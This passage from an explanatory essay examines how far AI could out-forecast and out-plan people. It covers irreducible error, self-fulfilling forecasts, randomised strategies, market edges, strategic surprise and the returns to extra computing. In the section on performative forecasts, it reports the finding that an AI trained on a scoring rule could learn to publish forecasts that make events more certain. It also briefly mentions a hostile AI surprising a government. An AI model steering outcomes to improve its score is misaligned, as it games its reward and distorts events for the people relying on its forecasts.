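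The essay's argument starts from chess. It argues that machines beat people there because people are slow, and that most real-world tasks don't need high-speed calculation. It admits that it's unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration. The essay describes itself as the statement of a worldview, and it doesn't estimate how large the irreducible error in geopolitics is.

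Daniel Reeves has offered a 2010 study he co-wrote as evidence of a related limit on prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on cinema takings. If markets full of motivated traders can barely beat a simple formula, there may be little left to predict.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that the simple models already had the most useful information. The football model knew both teams' recent results, and the film model knew how many screens would show the film and how many people were searching for it online. In football, using the market improved predictions half as much as knowing how good the two teams were. He also objects that football teams are too evenly matched to be a fair test, but Reeves and his colleagues had already looked separately at games between winning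 and losing teams. The market's advantage in those games was still small, with a typical error of 13.0 points compared with 13.5 for the simple model. This is a good reason to expect little improvement in football forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about wars and elections.

A long plateau in human performance doesn't prove that people have reached the limit of what can be predicted. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of protein structure prediction, where human accuracy stayed at around 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Speed wasn't the main obstacle. However, a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so the data already contained the answer, which may not be true of the data available to an election forecaster.

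Individual superforecasters aren't quite at the limit of what can be predicted. In Satopää and colleagues' analysis, their forecasts still contained some noise, which a team or a machine can reduce by averaging. Narayanan and Kapoor probably have this sort of minor weakness in mind, and removing it might not produce a large lead.

The main disagreement is about what limits prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute irreducible error to randomness in the events themselves. Lundberg and colleagues define it relative to what the forecaster knows, so an AI system that reads far more than any human team would have less irreducible error for the same election. Even if people make nearly perfect use of the information they have, a system with better information could beat them. How much better it would do depends on how much the extra information helps predict the result, which none of these studies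 measured for geopolitics.

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, distinguishes questions that need a better idea from questions for which the necessary data was never recorded. More intelligence helps a great deal with the first kind and much less with the second. Often we can find out which kind a question is only by trying to answer it, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that no method exists.

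### Alexander's test

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but in July 2026 he wrote that he had thought about this prediction for longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He proposed to test it by watching whether AI forecasting scores keep rising after they reach the level of the best people. If the scores flatten there, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right, and perhaps about persuasion too. If they keep rising, we should expect AI to go far beyond people in other skills. He thought the answer would start to emerge within a year and be decisive within two. In August he put the chance that AI would go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

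The scores so far are consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't forecast meaningfully better than trained people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says this prediction is already on its way to being wrong, and cites a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems reached rough parity about a year earlier than projected. But a tie is still compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

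*AI and Its Consequences*, a set of rival predictions, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. People may disagree about what "meaningfully" requires. Beating superforecasters who work without AI would count, and so would a better Brier score than a respected forecasting platform on a representative set of questions. In results from the summer of 2026, AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters. One system slightly beat market prices on ForecastBench, so someone could argue that it met the second condition, although not all of those questions are geopolitical. Narayanan and Kapoor use a stricter standard, because the people in their comparison can work in teams and use simple tools.

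If the scores do flatten, irreducible error may not be the cause, because AI systems that rely on market prices would tend to level off near the accuracy of the people who set those prices. If the scores keep rising, the systems may be reading more without reasoning any better. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by first giving people and machines the same evidence, then letting both search freely.

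The test also needs up-to-date forecasts from strong human teams. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the company has an open invitation for the leading AI developers to hold a proper contest against its superforecasters, and that none has accepted.

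## What happens to a forecast when other people react to it?

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather. If a radio station warns of a traffic jam, drivers may take other roads and the jam may never form. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling among trackers and self-defeating among hermits.

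### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a published forecast could make it wrong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls both proved that a correct public forecast can still exist.

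Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that publishing a forecast *p* of the candidate's vote share makes the actual share 0.6 − 0.3*p*. A forecast of 60% would produce a share of 42%. A forecast of 42% would produce 47.4%. To be right, the forecaster needs a number that still holds after people have reacted to it:

p = 0.6 − 0.3p, so p = 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.46

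If the forecaster publishes 46%, the candidate gets 46%. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.

A vote share can't be below 0% or above 100%, so a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. If the share changes without sudden jumps as the forecast rises, some forecast from 0% to 100% must be exactly right, even after voters react to it. The 1954 papers used a theorem that extends this reasoning to several quantities at once.

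The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that finding it requires knowing how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Suppose the reaction is only half as strong as the forecaster thinks, so the candidate's share is really 0.6 − 0.15*p*. The correct forecast is then 52%. If the forecaster publishes 46%, the candidate will get 53%, so in a two-way race the forecast will have picked the wrong winner.

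A pollster who can publish repeatedly could correct this mistake. In the original example, forecasts of 60%, 42%, 47.4% and 45.8% get closer to the fixed point because each error is 30% as large as the one before. If raising the forecast by one point lowered the share by more than one point, the errors would grow with each correction.

### When reactions jump

The proof also fails if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to students whose forecast falls below some threshold. Suppose students with a forecast below 50% get a tutor and 80% of them pass, while only 40% of the others pass. Then no forecast is right. If the school forecasts 40%, the students get tutors and 80% pass, but if it forecasts 80%, they get no tutors and 40%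 pass.

The school could get around this by giving a randomly chosen quarter of the students a forecast just under 50% and the rest a forecast of exactly 50%. On average half would pass, so the forecasts would look well calibrated. But they would not help anyone tell which students were likely to pass. Forecasting 40% for everyone would be wrong, but twice as many students would pass as if the school forecast 80%.

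Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn forecasts that are calibrated in this sense even when reactions jump. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. A school system may have thousands of similar students to learn from, but a government has far fewer similar wars. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another obstacle in a model of markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

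Perdomo also shows how rewarding accuracy can encourage a forecaster to influence events. In his example, an event's actual chance is always one percentage point away from the forecast, in the direction of 50%. The calibrated forecaster, who mixes forecasts of 50% and very slightly more, has a Brier score of about 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who forecasts 0% scores 0.01, because the event then happens only 1% of the time. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that an AI can improve its score both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. An AI trained on such a score could therefore learn to publish forecasts that make events more certain.

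### Holmes and Moriarty

A planner can avoid all this by keeping its forecasts private. But its opponents will still try to guess what it will do, and it has to guess what they will do in return. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann used an episode from a Sherlock Holmes story to analyse this problem in their 1944 book on game theory.

Holmes is on a train to Dover, from which he can escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, is following in a hired train. Holmes's train stops only once before Dover, at Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Holmes dies. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* gives the value that von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned to each outcome for Holmes. Moriarty's values are the same with the signs reversed.

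| | Moriarty goes to Dover | Moriarty stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes goes to Dover | −100 | 50 |
| Holmes gets off at Canterbury | 0 | −100 |

If Holmes reasons his way to one choice, a clever enough Moriarty can follow the same reasoning and meet him there. So Holmes should choose at random. If he goes to Dover with probability *p*, his average result is −100*p* when Moriarty goes to Dover and 150*p* − 100 when Moriarty stops at Canterbury. These are equal when *p* is 0.4. Holmes then averages −40 whatever Moriarty does, so Moriarty gains nothing by understanding him better. By the same method, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6, which gives Holmes a 48% chance of dying.

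Matching pennies is a simpler version. Two players simultaneously show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses a fair coin to decide will win half the time on average, even against a superintelligence. If the player instead shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices can win 60% of the rounds.

Randomising stops an opponent from out-predicting Holmes, but it doesn't make him safe. If Moriarty sent an accomplice to the other station, it wouldn't matter how Holmes chose.

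### How well people randomise

People often randomise badly. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students each play 300 rounds against a simple program and paid them for winning. The program looked for patterns in each student's recent moves. One part predicted the next move from only the last one, another from the last two, and so on up to five, or up to ten in a second version. In each round, the program used the prediction from whichever part had done best over the last few rounds.

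The program beat more than 95% of the students. One student, who was unusually predictable, lost 198 rounds and won only 47. Against the 11 people who faced the second version, the program finished about 36 rounds ahead on average, or 12 for every 100 played.

Other experiments suggest that people can do better. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* measured randomness by how far a computer could compress people's sequences of moves. During a competitive game, people's sequences could be statistically indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers, but they didn't stay that random outside the game. Still, a sequence that looks random by itself can depend on the opponent's last move. According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, researchers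 often look for a habit of repeating a winning move and switching after a loss.

People are also poor at spotting such habits in others. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) discusses an experiment in which people failed to adapt to complex patterns in an opponent's moves. So a machine may be able to exploit a person's habits even if that person couldn't exploit a machine that was just as predictable.

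Today's language models are predictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six of them, mostly smaller or cheaper models, on matching pennies with unequal prizes. In one version, the player who wanted to match could win a much larger prize on one option than on the other. That player should still choose each option half the time, because an opponent can expect them to favor the larger prize and avoid that option. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose the option with the larger prize between 95% and 99.7% of the time. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people did the same. An opponent who knew this could win almost every round.

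With a random number generator, the models could follow probabilities that Foster gave them, but most remained exploitable when they had to choose the probabilities themselves. A developer could probably fix this by having a separate program calculate the right mixture. Experience seems to help people. Foster cites studies in which professional tennis players and penalty takers came closer to the ideal mixture than people in laboratories do. A border patrol can also choose its routes by lottery, which makes them unpredictable to any opponent who can't see or rig the draw. In most of life, however, people don't draw lots, and a good forecaster can use their habits to help predict what they will do.

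### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was a limit of logic on predicting history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover in future, because anyone who could say now what the discovery was would already have made it.
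3. So nobody can predict the future course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

Popper applied the second step to machines as well as people. If a machine calculated its future results now, it would already have them, so they would no longer be future results.

The argument applies to the content of a discovery. People can often forecast that somebody will make a discovery, and roughly when, without knowing what it will be. For example, forecasters estimate the probability that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem without knowing the proof. Popper himself accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under particular conditions.

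Popper's argument is also weaker against a forecaster who can make the discovery first. Suppose an AI system works out in March how to build a much better battery, and human engineers would have needed until the following year. This is consistent with Popper's argument, because the system didn't predict its own discovery. But it can now predict what the engineers will probably find, buy up the materials they will need, and plan for a world they can't yet describe.

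The physicist Leo Szilard had such a lead in 1933, when he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. The leading expert, Ernest Rutherford, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms at the time. Szilard patented his idea and arranged for the British government to keep the patent secret. He foresaw the danger years before most physicists did, but he didn't know which element would work. Nobody did until chemists in Berlin accidentally split uranium in late 1938. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than people do, but it may still have to run some to answer questions about how nature behaves. It also could not get ahead of a rival that made discoveries just as quickly.

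### Why a market edge disappears

When one forecaster in a financial market is better than the rest, its own trades move the price and limit its profit. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 40 cents, and an AI system correctly thinks the event has a 50% chance. Other traders will sell it 1,000 contracts at 40 cents, another 1,000 at 41 cents, and so on. The system makes an expected 10 cents on each contract it buys at 40 cents, 9 cents on each at 41, and only 1 cent on each at 49, for a total expected profit of $550. At 50 cents it has no reason to buy more, so having ten times as much money wouldn't increase its profit.

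The purchases also move the price to match the system's forecast, so everyone else can now see the better estimate. If a rival system detects the same mistake, the two share the $550, or the faster one gets most of it. Traders can therefore lose their advantage even when their forecasts remain just as accurate.

Alexander gives the example of an AI forecasting company whose founder told him in the summer of 2026 that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes the founder's figure. At that rate, the money would have grown about 57,000-fold, doubling roughly every two weeks. Another seven months of the same growth would have turned the $2 million into about $114 billion.

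The founder didn't expect to repeat it. He told Alexander that there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and that his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar systems were starting to compete for what was left. Alexander thinks much of the advantage came from speed and diligence. A skilled person might spend hours finding a mispriced contract, and could invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can do this for hundreds of contracts a week.

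If the story is true, it shows that a better forecaster can make a lot of money in a market full of weaker ones, but that the opportunity shrinks as the forecaster exploits it. A larger market might take longer to exhaust. Another founder told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25%, though Alexander notes that this could be luck. A forecasting advantage may also last longer outside finance, because a trader's opinion shows up in prices within minutes, while a general or a political campaign may not learn for months how an opponent keeps anticipating their moves.

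### Can AI end strategic surprise?

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks these limits are worst in national security. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he argues that AI will not end surprise attacks and other intelligence failures.

Brenner begins with missing data. Intelligence on countries such as North Korea is hard to collect, and secrecy rules keep government departments from sharing what they have. A smarter forecaster couldn't make up for data that nobody collected. But in several of Brenner's examples, the data was available or could have been collected. He says there was ample evidence in 1973 that Egypt meant to cross the Suez Canal. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because of a political disagreement. A good forecaster could have pointed out how much a flight would reveal.

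Brenner also uses Cuba to warn against relying on history. CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there because it had never done anything like that before, and he thinks a system trained on the past would tend to make the same mistake. That is a risk, but such a system can still reason about a new situation. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on the war in the Middle East that began in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. The models saw only the news available at each of 11 points in the first days of the crisis. Some models anticipated escalation before the fighting started. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics involving many countries, and at first they tended to expect the war to be contained quickly. Because the study covered only one war and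 the researchers chose the questions after it had begun, it shows only that the mistake is avoidable.

Brenner says AI is making false information more common through deepfakes and mass-produced disinformation. An AI analyst can check a claim against many independent sources, which makes a deception harder to maintain. However, the deceiver can use AI to fake more of those sources, and nobody knows whether AI will help the deceiver or the analyst more.

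Closed minds are a different problem, because they limit what governments do with a good forecast rather than how good the forecast can be. Israel's head of military intelligence was certain in 1973 that Egypt wouldn't attack. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack was too improbable. Brenner is right that a leader can ignore a machine's warning as easily as a person's. An AI system that made its own decisions wouldn't have to convince anybody, although Brenner expects it to have biases of its own.

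Brenner's strongest point is that adversaries react. He cites Handel's paradox, that the riskier an attack is, the less the other side expects it, which makes it less risky. If a defender's AI starts to expect reckless attacks, the attacker can switch to something else, perhaps with advice from another AI. As the game of matching pennies shows, no amount of intelligence can fully overcome this. Greater intelligence can still narrow the possibilities, because an attacker can't move an army as quickly as it can change its plans. An attack that needs few people and little equipment is much harder to see coming.

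In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), Brenner expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting, and he considers even a few extra hours or days of warning valuable. His case against an all-seeing oracle is convincing, but an AI could fall well short of that and still foresee events much better than people do.

He is also writing about defenders, who have to anticipate every serious threat, while an attacker needs to keep only one plan secret. Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* lists recent surprises achieved by human planners, including the Hamas attacks on Israel in October 2023 and Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. Missing data, deception and closed minds make it harder for a government to avoid surprise, and would make it easier for a hostile AI to surprise it.

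## How much foresight does extra intelligence or computing buy?

Chaos, missing information and opponents who react all limit foresight. How much a forecaster gains by becoming cleverer before reaching those limits is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from human forecasters, board games, language models and weather forecasting. Only the evidence from games covers a wide range of ability, because programs surpassed the best human players long ago.

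### Do cleverer people forecast better?

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues compared the reasoning-test scores of 743 participants in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project with their accuracy on 199 forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.22, so test scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. A participant who scored one standard deviation above the group's average, higher than about five in six of the others, was typically only a fifth of a standard deviation more accurate than average.

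| Trait or circumstance | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often the person updated forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Frequent updating is the strongest predictor of accuracy partly because people who update can use later news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast of an event, the effect of updating disappeared and the other effects remained strong. More intelligent participants also updated more often, so some of the benefit of intelligence came through effort.

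The correlation of 0.22 probably understates how much intelligence matters in the wider population. Everyone in the tournament had a degree, and they averaged 2.10 on a three-question test of careful reasoning, close to the 2.18 averaged by MIT students. A correlation shrinks when people's scores are similar, just as height predicts little about performance among professional basketball players. If test scores in the wider population were spread out one and a half times as much, the same relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.32.

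Practice may make up for some differences in ability. Scores on a pattern-recognition test correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions of the tournament, but at only 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years, and that cognitive ability and practice both helped, largely independently of each other.

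Tests designed to find good forecasters predict forecasting accuracy much better than ordinary intelligence tests do. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, chose each person's next test according to how well they had done so far, and the resulting scores were closely related to forecasting accuracy in a second group of people. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a study led by Mark Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in accuracy. The test includes some real forecasting questions as well as puzzles, so this result partly shows that people who forecast well on one set of questions forecast well on another. A forecaster's blog post, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that the puzzles alone explained about 40% in an earlier version, equivalent to a correlation of 0.63. Two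 skills improved the predictions even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence: taking account of how often similar events happen, and revising a probability correctly when new evidence arrives.

There are several likely reasons the newer tests explain so much more than 5%. The researchers used more tests, and in Merkle and colleagues' first study they recruited people on Facebook, who were probably more varied than the volunteers for a geopolitical tournament. All the forecasting questions in that study were about the future value of a data series, and predicting that is more like continuing a row of numbers in a puzzle than predicting a coup is.

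The blog post also reports that the test is better at picking out the worst forecasters than the best. This could mean that extra cognitive ability helps less near the top, or only that the puzzles are too easy to separate very able people. All the participants were human, so we can't infer from these correlations what would happen far beyond the human range.

### The heads of Swedish companies

Barak and Edelman also cite average scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, as evidence that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions.

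| Occupation (men only) | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 1.2 |

The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. They conclude that fast processing helps more with the medium-term decisions of doctors, lawyers and engineers.

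However, the same pattern would appear if extra intelligence helped leaders however clever they already were, but firms also cared about other things. Suppose a company picks its head for overall suitability, which depends on energy, social skill, experience and contacts as well as cognitive ability. If cognitive ability has a correlation of 0.28 with suitability, people three standard deviations above the mean in suitability would average 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. That is almost exactly what the heads of large Swedish firms scored. Yet in this example each extra point of ability improves a leader by the same amount, so there are no diminishing returns.

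Doctors may score higher simply because medical schools select on academic results. Among the company heads, scores rise with the size of the firm, which we wouldn't expect if intelligence stopped being useful as decisions got more complicated.

Barak and Edelman partly answer this by arguing that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it were worth it. But a board has to choose from the people who exist. If cognitive ability were independent of the other qualities a chief executive needs, only one person in a million would be in the top 0.1% for both, so most boards would have to compromise. An AI developer might be able to raise a system's cognitive ability without giving up anything else.

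The division of jobs by time horizon is also Barak and Edelman's judgment. A reader of their essay objected that scientists often follow very long plans, while many companies concentrate on the next quarter. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. The Swedish figures show who gets which job, but to measure the returns to intelligence, we'd need to know how much better the cleverer people in each job perform.

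### Twice the computing in a board game

Games make this easier to measure, because researchers can give one program more computing power and leave everything else the same. The FLAIRS paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* describes an experiment with the chess program Stockfish. The program played the first 20 moves of 100 games against itself. The researchers then had it choose the next move in each game several times, doubling the number of positions it examined each time. They compared its choices with the three best moves according to a four-hour search of about 17 billion positions.

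Stockfish's choices improved quickly at first as it searched more positions, then levelled off. It was as likely to find one of the best moves after examining 8 million positions as after a billion. After about half a million positions, each further doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. The paper concludes that huge increases in computing bring only modest gains.

But the paper also says that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games. This is a lead of 70 to 147 points on chess's Elo rating scale. If every doubling added 70 points, ten doublings would add 700, and the program would score about 98% against its original version. So the 5% figure is compatible with very large gains in strength.

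Those gains are real only if the new moves are better. Between 8 million and a billion positions, Stockfish's choices kept changing without getting closer to the three best moves, so many of the changes may have been between moves of roughly equal value. The researchers could have tested this by playing the versions against each other. They avoided win rates because a player who wins every game might be twice as good as the opponent or a million times as good, but that isn't a problem when the two versions are close in strength.

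The experiment also used Stockfish to judge which moves were good, so it couldn't detect mistakes that Stockfish makes however long it searches. As the paper mentions, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish decisively in a 1,000-game match. A better method can therefore still improve a program a great deal when more searching barely helps.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs like AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and measured how often they won on boards of different sizes. While more training still helped, ten times as much computing added about 500 Elo points. That is about 150 points per doubling, so a program trained with twice as much computing as its opponent wins roughly two games in three. On each board size, the gains stopped once the programs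 played almost perfectly, and larger boards took much more computing to master.

### Better language models

Language models have improved steadily at forecasting too. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger calculated in October 2025 that the best Brier score on ForecastBench (lower is better) was falling by about 0.016 a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101. At that rate, models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, and they reached rough parity by July.

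It isn't clear whether progress slowed near the top. Bastani and colleagues warned in October that "the last mile might prove hardest". The following January, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, which fits the trend. But 0.102 was no better than GPT-4.5's score in October, although scores shift a little as more questions resolve. The 0.117 and 0.102 scores also aren't quite comparable, because the first came from a language model on its own, without access to news, and the second came from an xAI system that searched the web and averaged eight forecasts. On a different set of questions, the bots in Metaculus's contests made no clear progress against professionals for a year and then caught up almost completely.

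Part of the improvement on ForecastBench comes from using market prices well. Cassi AI's system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders the forecast if the two are far apart. This step alone improved its score by nearly 0.01, equal to about seven months of progress at the usual rate. On market questions where models couldn't see the price, their scores improved by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as when they could see it. Their scores were much worse to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

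A stricter test is whether a model's forecasts add information to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found that leading models added close to zero information, and that this hadn't improved in two years of larger models. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round with human forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a full forecasting system that searches the news. The system was less accurate than prices from busy prediction markets, but averaging the two beat the price alone, so its forecasts must have contained information that the price lacked. If both results are right, giving a model a system for finding new information may add more to a market price than making the model larger.

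In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested whether forecasting skill was linked to general ability in models from 2024. Models that people preferred in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers, also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training computing was 0.67, and each tenfold increase in computing went with a Brier score about 0.028 lower. This estimate is rough, because its p-value of 0.046 implies that it came from only about nine models. The upper estimate of the computing a model would need to match superforecasters was nearly 900 times the lower one.

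That line also can't stay straight. Superforecasters scored 0.096 in that round. If a model matched that, three more tenfold increases in computing would take its score to 0.012, and a fourth would make it negative, which is impossible. The gains have to shrink before the model reaches the irreducible error, but the line doesn't show where that is. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't think AI systems have exhausted ForecastBench, because the superforecasters' score is a human reference point, not a limit.

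The kind of ability matters as well as the amount. Csaszar and colleagues compared the 19 language models in their Kickstarter experiment on three standard tests. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that need expert reasoning, explained about a third of the differences in how well the models ranked the projects. Scores on a test of broad knowledge explained 4%, and scores on a coding test explained 9%. This is only weak evidence, because there were just 19 models and several were closely related, and it doesn't show that better reasoning caused the better rankings. It does fit the evidence from humans, where particular reasoning skills mattered beyond general intelligence.

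### A day per decade

Zhang and colleagues reported that useful weather forecasts gained three days of range over 30 years, or roughly a day per decade. Between 1993 and 2019, the speed of the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list increased more than two-million-fold. Even if faster computers had produced all the improvement in forecasts, each tenfold increase in speed would have added less than half a day. The true figure is lower because satellites and better ways of combining measurements also contributed.

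One reason is that adding detail requires much more computing. A weather model calculates conditions at points on a grid. Halving the distance between points quadruples the number of points across the map and requires time steps half as long, so the model needs about eight times as much computing, even without more layers of air. Small errors in the starting measurements then grow exponentially, as in the horizon formula, which cancels much of the benefit of the finer grid.

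The returns also depend on how difficult the forecast is. Barak and Edelman quote Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to focus on questions of middling difficulty, because a rule of thumb is good enough for the easiest ones and nothing works on the hardest. A huge computer, for example, is most useful for weather forecasts a few days ahead. It adds little to a forecast for the next hour, when looking out of the window works well, or for a particular day next year.

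### What else is in short supply

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a way to compare cases like these in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to production, which depends on what else is scarce. An air force with too few planes gains little from training another pilot. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", and lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

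- the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and machines take time to build
- a lack of data
- inherent complexity, including chaos
- people's laws, habits and unwillingness to change
- the laws of physics

He expects a powerful AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around the laws of physics. For instance, it could design experiments that yield more data.

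The list helps explain why the returns are so steep in board games. A Hex program has the exact rules and the full board position, and it can play millions of practice games, so computing is almost its only constraint. A weather model starts from inaccurate measurements of a chaotic atmosphere, so the returns to more computing are much flatter. Geopolitical forecasting is probably in between. More computing can easily reduce noise, and noise reduction accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, but beyond that it helps only if it yields new information.

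### Small gains and large prizes

In games, language models and weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. Chess programs still far surpassed every human player, although the FLAIRS paper treats this growing need for computing as a reason to expect little from a superintelligence. The benefit depends on how much each improvement is worth. A gain of 150 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.4, so five such gains turn an even match into one where the stronger side scores almost 99%. Five half-day gains would extend weather forecasts by two and a half days, which would be useful but wouldn't help anyone who needs to know next month's weather.

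Extra steps of foresight matter most when there is a rival. The FLAIRS paper gives the example of an accountant who saves clients 3% more tax than others do. Clients who can choose will prefer that accountant, so a small difference in skill can lead to a large difference in business. The paper concludes that a machine could take people's jobs by being slightly better than they are. This is in tension with its reassurance that a modest advantage in planning wouldn't let a machine outsmart us.

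Repetition has a similar effect. A gambler who wins 52% of bets at even odds has little advantage on any one of them. The chance of being ahead is about 89% after 1,000 bets and nearly 100% after 10,000. A trader or an advertiser can make that many decisions, but a government choosing whether to go to war can't.

When a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, overall accuracy can be a poor guide to results. The projects in the Kickstarter experiment raised between $10 and about $482,000. Csaszar and colleagues calculated how much each forecaster's top five picks had raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. Random picks would average 19%. The best investor's picks reached about 50%. The managers' combined ranking reached 85%, even though it was much less accurate overall, because most of its mistakes were among mediocre projects. The most successful project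 alone raised about 41% of the top five's total, and anyone who left it out would have scored below 75%. With only 30 projects, the managers may have been lucky to include it.

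## How hard is long-range planning, in theory and for today's AI agents?

Even a manager with excellent forecasts has to choose a good plan, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. A longer plan also has more steps that can go wrong. Mathematicians and computer scientists have learned a good deal about both problems. In 2026, several groups tested how AI systems handle them by putting the systems in charge of simulated companies.

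### How possible futures multiply

Suppose the manager of the coffee chain's new shop can take one of ten actions each month, such as cutting a price or hiring someone. There are 100 possible sequences of actions over two months and a trillion over a year. If the rival café can respond in five ways each month, there are 50 combinations a month and about 2.4 × 10²⁰ possible sequences over a year. A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need about 7,700 years to check them all. A computer a million times faster could look only about three and a half months further ahead in the same time.

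The manager can avoid most of this work if the current situation is fully visible and nothing earlier affects what happens next. Many histories lead to the same situation, so the manager can make one plan for that situation instead of one for each history. Suppose there are 1,000 possible situations, each a combination of cash, customers and the rival's prices. The manager works out the best action in each situation for the last month, uses those answers to find the best actions for the month before, and continues back to the present. A one-year plan then takes about 120 million calculations (12 months × 1,000 situations × 10 actions × 1,000 situations that might follow). Doubling the length of the plan only doubles the work. The mathematician Richard Bellman described this method, dynamic programming, in 1957.

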